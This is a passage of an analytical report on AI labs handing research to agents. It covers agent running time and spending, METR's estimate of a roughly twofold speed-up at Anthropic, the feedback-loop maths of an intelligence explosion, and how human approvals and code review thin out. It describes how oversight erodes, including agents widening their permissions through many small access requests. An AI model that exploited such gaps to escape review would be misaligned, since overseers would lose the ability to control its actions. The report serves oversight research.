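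Some of the additional code was clearly useful. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened without Claude. But agents can also produce code of little value, which is why Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

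Google describes its use of AI more loosely. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, the company reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". A programmer who accepts an occasional suggested line could fit that description, and so could one who hasn't written any code for months. The statement describes how widely Google's staff use AI, so it can't be compared with the share of code that Claude writes at Anthropic.

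### Agents' hours and spending at OpenAI

By OpenAI's count, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labour by mid-August. The true figure may be higher, because the count leaves out some agent use. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Those hours come from several agents running at once, including agents that other agents started, so they don't amount to three extra days of research. An agent that watches a training run all night presumably adds as much running time as one that spends the night writing a new training program.

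By October, OpenAI's agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as long as in May, according to Infobae. Because calendar days include weekends, that is about 8 agent-workdays for each day worked by someone on a five-day week, roughly 2.6 times the August level. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at busy times, and more than a tenth had at least 16.

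OpenAI also publishes the dollar value of its researchers' agent use, calculated at the prices it charges outside customers. The September figures below come from TechRadar.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

In late March, the median was still about $14 a day, according to Tunguz, an investor who read it off OpenAI's chart. It has risen enormously since then, but spending is a poor measure of delegation because it also goes up when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they hand over no more work. This may partly explain why median spending quadrupled between August and October while running time rose only 2.6-fold, although the first figure is a median and the second an average. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation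 as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The averaging method can also change the result. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the company's weekly output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For the average employee, the share was just over 85%. The company-wide figure is higher because the heaviest users generate so much of the total.

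OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more informative about control. OpenAI sorted the tokens that agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August, and research and infrastructure code was still by far the largest, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens.

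This fits OpenAI's claim that people still set its research priorities, but only weakly supports it. A recommendation to start a three-month training run can fit in one sentence, while the code for the run may take thousands of lines. Even if agents recommended every major decision at OpenAI, planning would still be a tiny fraction of what they write. To measure how much agents influence decisions, OpenAI would have to count decisions instead of how much text agents produce.

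### An outside check

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Epoch AI looked for signs of delegation in Codex's public code repository. It examined 7,524 merged pull requests (sets of proposed code changes that were accepted) from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors.

Epoch AI used three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. It took the median of the three estimates and added up each contributor's hours for each day. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so a total above that suggests that AI did much of the work.

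In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only 101 working days, about two of which exceeded 24 hours. The third quarter of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 422 working days, of which 0.7% exceeded 24 hours. The increase is probably real, but its size depends heavily on which quarter it is measured from.

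The estimates of hours are also rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR found that estimates from a similar method were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates. However, METR gave its models full records of the agents' work, while Epoch AI gave its models only the changes and some information about them.

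About three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter were still below 12 hours. Some of these contributors may have spent the rest of the day on code that isn't public, but the typical day in this repository looked like one a hard-working engineer could manage alone. Epoch AI's data stop in mid-June, when agents at OpenAI had only just begun to run for more hours than people worked, so they miss most of the later growth. They also cover a coding product, not the pipelines that train OpenAI's models.

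### What the measures reveal about authority

The table compares these measures with the four-step scale, in which agents suggest actions (step 1), act after approval (step 2), act before review (step 3) or act mostly without review (step 4).

| Measure | Date and reading | What it counts | Who measured it | Step it can help identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | February 2026: under 1%; August 2026: 26% | Work that Claude mostly completes while a person supervises | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Step 2 or 3, but not which |
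| Claude's share of code | Before February 2025: low single digits; May 2026: over 80% | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic | Step 1 or higher |
| Google's use of AI | Quoted in September 2026: almost all coding work | Work in which staff use AI at all | Google, quoted by Chan and colleagues | Step 1 or higher |
| Agents' running time | August 2026: 3.1 workdays; October 2026: about 8 | Eight-hour blocks of running time per human workday | OpenAI; October converted from calendar days | Some sign of step 3 for small actions |
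| Median spending on agents | August 2026: over $600 a day; October 2026: $2,400 | Agent use at list prices | OpenAI | None |
| Planning by agents | January to August 2026: minimal | Share of the tokens that agents produce | OpenAI | Step 1, for decisions |
| Days with over 24 hours of work | Second quarter of 2025: 2%; of 2026: 8% | Estimated time needed without AI | Epoch AI, with three companies' models as judges | None |

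The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much authority AI has, because it doesn't cover what happens between writing a change and merging it. Two companies could both report that AI writes 95% of their code. In one, an engineer reads every change and decides whether to merge it, which puts the company's agents on step 2. In the other, changes merge automatically and engineers look at a few of them each week, which puts its agents on step 4.

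Counting lines of code also underweights small changes with large effects. A thousand-line charting tool counts a thousand times as much as one line that commits a cluster to a month of training.

One episode at Anthropic reveals more about how much work has been delegated to Claude than the share of code it writes. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and found the one causing the crashes. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. Claude needed permission to work on live research infrastructure, but the fix may have added almost nothing to its share of the code.

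Of the measures in the table, running time best indicates how much people can review. A researcher who spent eight hours only supervising agents would have had about 19 minutes for each agent-hour in August, and seven or eight minutes in October. An agent can take dozens of actions in an hour, so people can't have considered many of them beforehand. Many of OpenAI's agents therefore probably took small steps, such as editing a file or running a test, before anyone reviewed them, if anyone reviewed them at all.

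This doesn't mean they could start large training runs. An agent may run all day inside an isolated container with no access to the shared cluster, and an agent with permission to cancel other teams' jobs could have the same running time.

### What an independent series would need

Toner and colleagues say that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR (2026) adds that reports of what AI has contributed are biased towards successes. Companies have less reason to announce their agents' failures than their successes. A useful series of reports would therefore have to include failures and appear on fixed dates, even when the numbers are embarrassing or dull.

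It would also need the same unit at every company. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while OpenAI reports agent-workdays per human workday. Without the number of people in Anthropic's research teams, we can't tell from these figures which company has delegated more.

An index like Anthropic's would be more credible if evaluators drew tasks at random from complete logs, since Slack messages cover only what people chose to mention. If the true share is about 26%, a random sample of roughly 800 tasks would estimate it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. People from outside the company could rate some of the same tasks and publish how often they disagreed with the rating model. Whenever the company replaced that model, it could have the new one rate an old sample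 too, to avoid mistaking a change of rater for a change in the work.

Even a perfect version of that index would measure only who did the work. To measure authority, evaluators would need to know, for each job on a cluster, whether an agent started it, whether a person approved it beforehand, and whether anyone reviewed it later. They would also need to weight each job by how much computing it used. Suppose agents start 900 of a cluster's 1,000 monthly jobs without approval, and people approve the other 100, which use 95% of the computing. Agents control 90% of the jobs but only 5% of the computing, and a company could truthfully publish whichever figure it preferred.

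Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor its metrics. Campbell reports that the company thinks other laboratories could reproduce its index, with third parties validating the results. These checks would address much of the doubt about the rater. But records of who approved each job are mostly in cluster schedulers and permission systems, so the evaluators would need access to those as well as the messages and documents used for the current index.

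## Whether delegation speeds up research enough to feed on itself

Agents can work for thousands of hours without making AI progress much faster, because whatever people still do takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to explain the limits of parallel computers, gives the size of this effect. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the whole runs *S* times faster, where

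*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents make 80 days of work in a 100-day project go ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the 20 days of human work, so the project could never run more than five times faster.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research. Under Amdahl's law, even if that work had taken no time, research overall would have been only 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace, Anthropic would also have needed the other 74% to run about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's index counts work rather than hours, but it suggests that much of any doubling has to come from tasks people still direct closely.

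### When progress speeds itself up

Amdahl's law describes a single gain in speed, but faster research should also produce better models, which could speed up research again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with one number, the returns to research effort (*r*).

In the simplest version, *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose agents do all the research, and a company can run twice as many of them on its chips each time its software efficiency doubles. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are twice as many agents to do it, so it takes as long as the last one. If *r* is above 1, the number of agents grows faster than the work each doubling requires, so each doubling comes sooner than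 the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table below is this report's calculation from that formula. It assumes that twice as many agents do research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes five months, about the current rate in Kwa's model.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency gain needed before progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
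|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.0 | The same | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | A millionfold | About 3.4 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | About 130-fold | About 16 months |

The last two rows use the published estimates. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI research and found central estimates for *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

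Both estimates in the table are above 1, but only the upper one gets there that soon. At the lower estimate, 1.2, software would first have to become a million times more efficient, and that much improvement may not be possible.

These estimates are also uncertain. Chan and colleagues say the finding relies on limited data and stylised assumptions. To estimate *r* properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, computing for experiments and computing for agents, but companies mostly don't publish this. Historical data also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and *r* may be different for agents.

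Agents still do only part of the research, so a gain in software efficiency expands the effective workforce by a smaller percentage. In the same simple model, progress speeds itself up only if a 10% gain in efficiency adds more than about 8% to the effective workforce when *r* is 1.2, or more than about 5% when *r* is 1.9. A company can therefore reach the point where the loop sustains itself well before full automation, but only if each new model makes research noticeably more productive than the last.

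Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automation were still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. They cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues.

Outsiders would need several measurements over time to tell whether the speedup from delegation is feeding on itself, and so far they have only one good measurement. A doubling in the pace of research doesn't settle the question, because if agents made research twice as fast but never got better at it, progress would continue at the new pace without accelerating.

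### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The AI news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on agents.

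METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

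The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data. To guard against the same problem, Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways when it looks for acceleration. One version keeps only models that beat every earlier release, and another keeps only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

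METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The study's biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted evidence including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the trend AI caused and whether it will continue. Those judgements matter most for deciding whether the loop could sustain itself.

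Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI publishes more detailed data.

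METR had some reasons to be lenient. It depends on companies for access, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, and took no compensation beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It also criticised Anthropic openly, which makes it less likely that the company shaped the conclusion.

### The twofold threshold

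Anthropic assesses in its risk reports whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, because its Responsible Scaling Policy treats dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements.

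The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further after reading METR's November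 findings, and Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The two numbers also use different baselines. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, whereas the August report compares research with AI to research without it. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise. Other improvements alone would have brought it to 1.2, so the newer AI systems made research about 1.7 times as fast. But AI was already helping before October 2025. If it made research 20% faster then, by October 2026 AI was making research almost exactly twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

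The feedback loop does not change abruptly when the speed-up reaches a factor of two, though a policy needs a threshold and two is easy to remember. A company whose speed-up had risen from 1.2 to 1.8 in six months would have more reason to worry about runaway progress than one whose speed-up had stayed at 2.1 for two years.

### How the estimate compares with others

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising before METR published its figure of 1.9. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic describes its tests of that model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because METR included data from newer, unreleased models. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore partly reflects a change in the data, and is only weak evidence that progress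 sped up between the two estimates.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise risen at the old rate. A single jump would be much less worrying than a steeper trend, because it could come from one unusually large model and might never happen again. dprkay (2026) tested the single-jump argument in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, by redrawing METR's chart in several ways. The data fitted a jump at Mythos quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. This informal exercise suggests that a one-off jump explains some of METR's 1.9 and that progress has still become faster.

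METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either explanation would make it risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

Naam offers a third explanation, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers. A company can usually improve faster by adopting methods that others have already proved. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff,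 experiments and data. Some of the additional spending presumably pays for agents, so the explanation based on spending overlaps with the one based on AI.

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks misrepresent real research. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's estimates from OpenAI's and Google's actual research tasks are in minutes. This is a strong reason not to convert index scores into hours of work, but it doesn't refute METR's estimate, which compares two rates on the same index. The rate could have doubled even if the index exaggerates how useful every model is.

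The index's focus on checkable tasks would matter more if models had improved mainly at those tasks. METR lists this focus as one reason its estimate may be too high, and another is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated improvements in models' real-world effects. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure, based on METR's tests of public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), so the next estimate may be less certain than this one.

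### What researchers say their agents are worth

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. According to the Indian Express, staff who used the best internal model in October thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. In May, after an earlier review, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic survey more people and give them more precise options.

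Part of the difference comes from what people mean by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding definition. Under it, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely. A programmer who finishes a script 12 times faster could honestly report a twelvefold gain without coming close to this standard.

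OpenAI more usefully asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may undervalue colleagues when they don't have to name who would go. But the result is in the same range as METR's estimate, which makes it easier to believe than a factor of 12.

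The same survey suggests that computing matters at least as much as people. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up only 30% of the team's computing to keep the agents. Since the agents' benefit is the same in both questions, losing 30% of computing seems to hurt about as much as losing 40% of the staff. That is a problem for the feedback loop because agents can add to the workforce much faster than a company can add chips.

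### What could stop the loop

If agents gave a company ten times as many workers but it had the same number of chips, each worker would have a tenth as much computing power for experiments. Better ideas could make up for some of this, because a careful researcher runs fewer useless experiments. But if every promising idea needs a test of a certain size, most of the extra workers would spend their time waiting for chips.

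Whitfill and Wu examined this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. If the largest run becomes ten times bigger and each useful experiment must grow with it, the same computing budget allows only a tenth as many experiments.

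Nobody knows whether tests have to grow like that. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a frontier model. But they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and agents might find better ways to do so. METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of computing for experiments in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the details.

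Long training runs also limit progress, because adding researchers doesn't make a run finish sooner. Suppose each new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. Agents that did the research ten times faster would shorten the cycle from six months to 3.3, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant research could only double the pace at which new models arrive, although each might be a bigger improvement on the last.

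Developers can get around this by training more efficiently, or by improving a finished model through post-training instead of starting again. Anthropic may already do so. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, but the runs may have overlapped, so this doesn't show how long each took. dprkay suspects that some of the models on METR's chart are different versions of the same pre-trained model, which would let Anthropic produce several improved models from one long run.

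Tasks that are hard to automate could be the most persistent obstacle. By Amdahl's law, if people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can become at most ten times faster, and if they have to do 5%, at most 20 times. OpenAI's agents, for instance, finish only a quarter of the tasks that involve writing code to serve models. Better agents may eventually take over such tasks, so how much they hold research back depends on whether the manual share shrinks fast enough to raise the limit before research reaches it.

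Davidson and colleagues (2026), cited by Chan and colleagues, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks. There is little evidence on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much they will slow everything else. This uncertainty could explain most of the disagreement between early and late forecasts, because when only a few per cent of the work is still manual, a small change in that share makes a large difference to the maximum speed of research.

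Data may be less of an obstacle for AI research than for other fields. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But agents can generate their own training data wherever they can quickly test whether an attempt worked, as they can in much of AI research. Models could therefore keep getting better at improving AI while their progress in other fields slows.

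The evidence suggests that delegating research to AI has begun to speed it up, but the resulting feedback loop may not yet sustain itself. Agents probably account for most of a roughly twofold speed-up at one company, and nobody has publicly identified an obstacle that would soon stop further gains. The main reason for doubt is that *r* has never been measured with agents doing the research, and estimates from human research are close enough to 1 that a shortage of computing power could keep the loop from sustaining itself.

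### What a faster pace would do to the date of broad control

Forecasts that assume a speed-up predict capable agents sooner. At a doubling time of four months, the 80% time horizon would reach one month of work in February 2028. If the doubling time halved to two months in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length around June 2027. With a speed-up factor of 1.3 instead, METR's lower figure, the date would be about October 2027, and with a factor of 3, its upper figure, about April 2027.

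These dates are probably too early. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, so the four-month doubling time may already include some of it. The calculation also applies Anthropic's pace to a trend that covers several companies, and assumes that faster progress on benchmarks lengthens time horizons in proportion.

Speeding up research increases the share of a project's time taken up by human approvals. This gives companies more reason to remove them, though the speed-up does not itself change an agent's credentials. Suppose approvals originally took up 5% of a project's time. If everything else ran twice as fast, they would take up almost 10%, and removing them would make the project about 11% faster. If everything else ran ten times as fast, they would take up about a third, and removing them would make the project more than 50% faster. A cautious company could easily forgo an 11% gain,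 but would find a 50% gain much harder to refuse if a rival had already removed its own approvals.

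## How quickly permissions widen and human review thins

A company may take years to remove approvals even when it has a good reason to. The best evidence on how quickly this happens comes from users of coding agents and from one software company's code review records. In both cases, agents gained a lot of freedom within a year. There is much less public evidence about large training runs and model releases, which matter most for control of research infrastructure.

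### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to measure how much freedom people give its models. At the time, Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

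This change can happen within five months. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had completed them in that time, an average of about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting than others from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the difference.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users still supervise the agent, but they now watch it and step in instead of approving each action. They have moved from step 2 to step 3 on the four-step scale. Not every interruption was oversight. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because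 Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 12% of the cases where it stopped, it asked for credentials or access it didn't have. An agent's permissions can therefore widen through many small requests, each of which looks reasonable to a user who wants the task finished.

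The evidence on uninterrupted working time is more mixed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were rising as well as the models' abilities. But the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived.

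Anthropic says that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make similar claims. All three companies sell AI models, so they benefit if customers believe this. The claim is more convincing when applied to how Anthropic's own staff use Claude. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

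### When the default changes

Developers sometimes widen permissions for users by changing a default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own environment. All other actions run without a permission prompt. The agent returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

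Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission requests. In a controlled study, it also gave 1,053 paid testers working with the agent a dangerous command disguised as a routine request. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time if they had already seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier caught it 89% of the time.

Paid testers have less to lose than an engineer whose own database is at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, the difference is so large that manual approval probably protects users much less than they assume. This makes it more reasonable to remove approval prompts, at least where an automatic check replaces them. It also gives reason to doubt that agents on step 2 of the scale are always under closer control than agents on step 3.

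For business customers, auto mode remained optional at first so that their administrators could evaluate it, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too within about a month. Anthropic's own staff had adopted it earlier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that two of them told him in July that "almost every single person uses auto mode" at the company.

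### What happened to code review when output doubled

A team's habits are harder to change than one person's settings, because each member's work passes through other people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

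Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared each person's monthly output before and after starting, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of changes that reached everyone at once, such as pressure from management. It can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of developers' choices about when to start and how heavily to use it.

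Average output per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output to about 1.5 times what it would have been. Output hardly changed when the target was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after roughly nine months of use.

Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold in total while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

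The table below is this report's own calculation from these shares. It shows what happened to every 100 pull requests as the total grew to 310.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company were commenting on more pull requests than before, but nine times as many changes were merged without any human review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Human review thinned mainly because agents produced more code than reviewers had time to read.

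Pull requests were already taking longer to finish before the company made its largest changes to the process. The time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For those that received a human review with comments, it stayed high, at about 73 hours compared with 63 before AI use took off. The company got faster by giving fewer changes this kind of review. Towards the end of the study it began to let some through on AI review and automatic approval, evidently because its managers had decided that waiting for people caused too much delay.

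They also had little visible reason to reverse the decision. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects that take longer to appear. A subtle error in a training pipeline could easily be such a defect, because its effects might show up only in the finished model.

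The researchers consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on what engineers could spend on coding tools, and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was 12%, which was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

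This upper bound may be too low for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the same advantages and can use new models before anyone else. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code was also far larger than the doubling that overwhelmed reviewers at this company.

### Reviewing code at AI developers

An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading her colleagues' changes would need a full working day to read eight times as many. In June, Anthropic predicted that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Anthropic did not report that review was already delaying its research.

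An automated Claude reviewer already checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters Anthropic's shared codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But the test didn't cover bugs that people catch and the automated reviewer misses, so it doesn't show what the company would lose if people stopped reading the code altogether.

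Some researchers have already stopped reading most AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic on its third step, where reviews are automatic and people intervene only in exceptional cases. He says the company is pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents. These are individual impressions, but they come from people who do the work.

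Public projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts that run fleets of agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in the projects it covered were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little or no previous ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

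He and colleagues found no such leniency towards AI at their company. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely to receive a human review as the others. The difference may arise because a company can tell an employee to review a colleague's work, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

Less reading may also make people worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. If the same happens at AI companies, human review will be hard to restore after a few years without it, because fewer people will be able to do it well.

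### Which permissions agents hold inside AI companies

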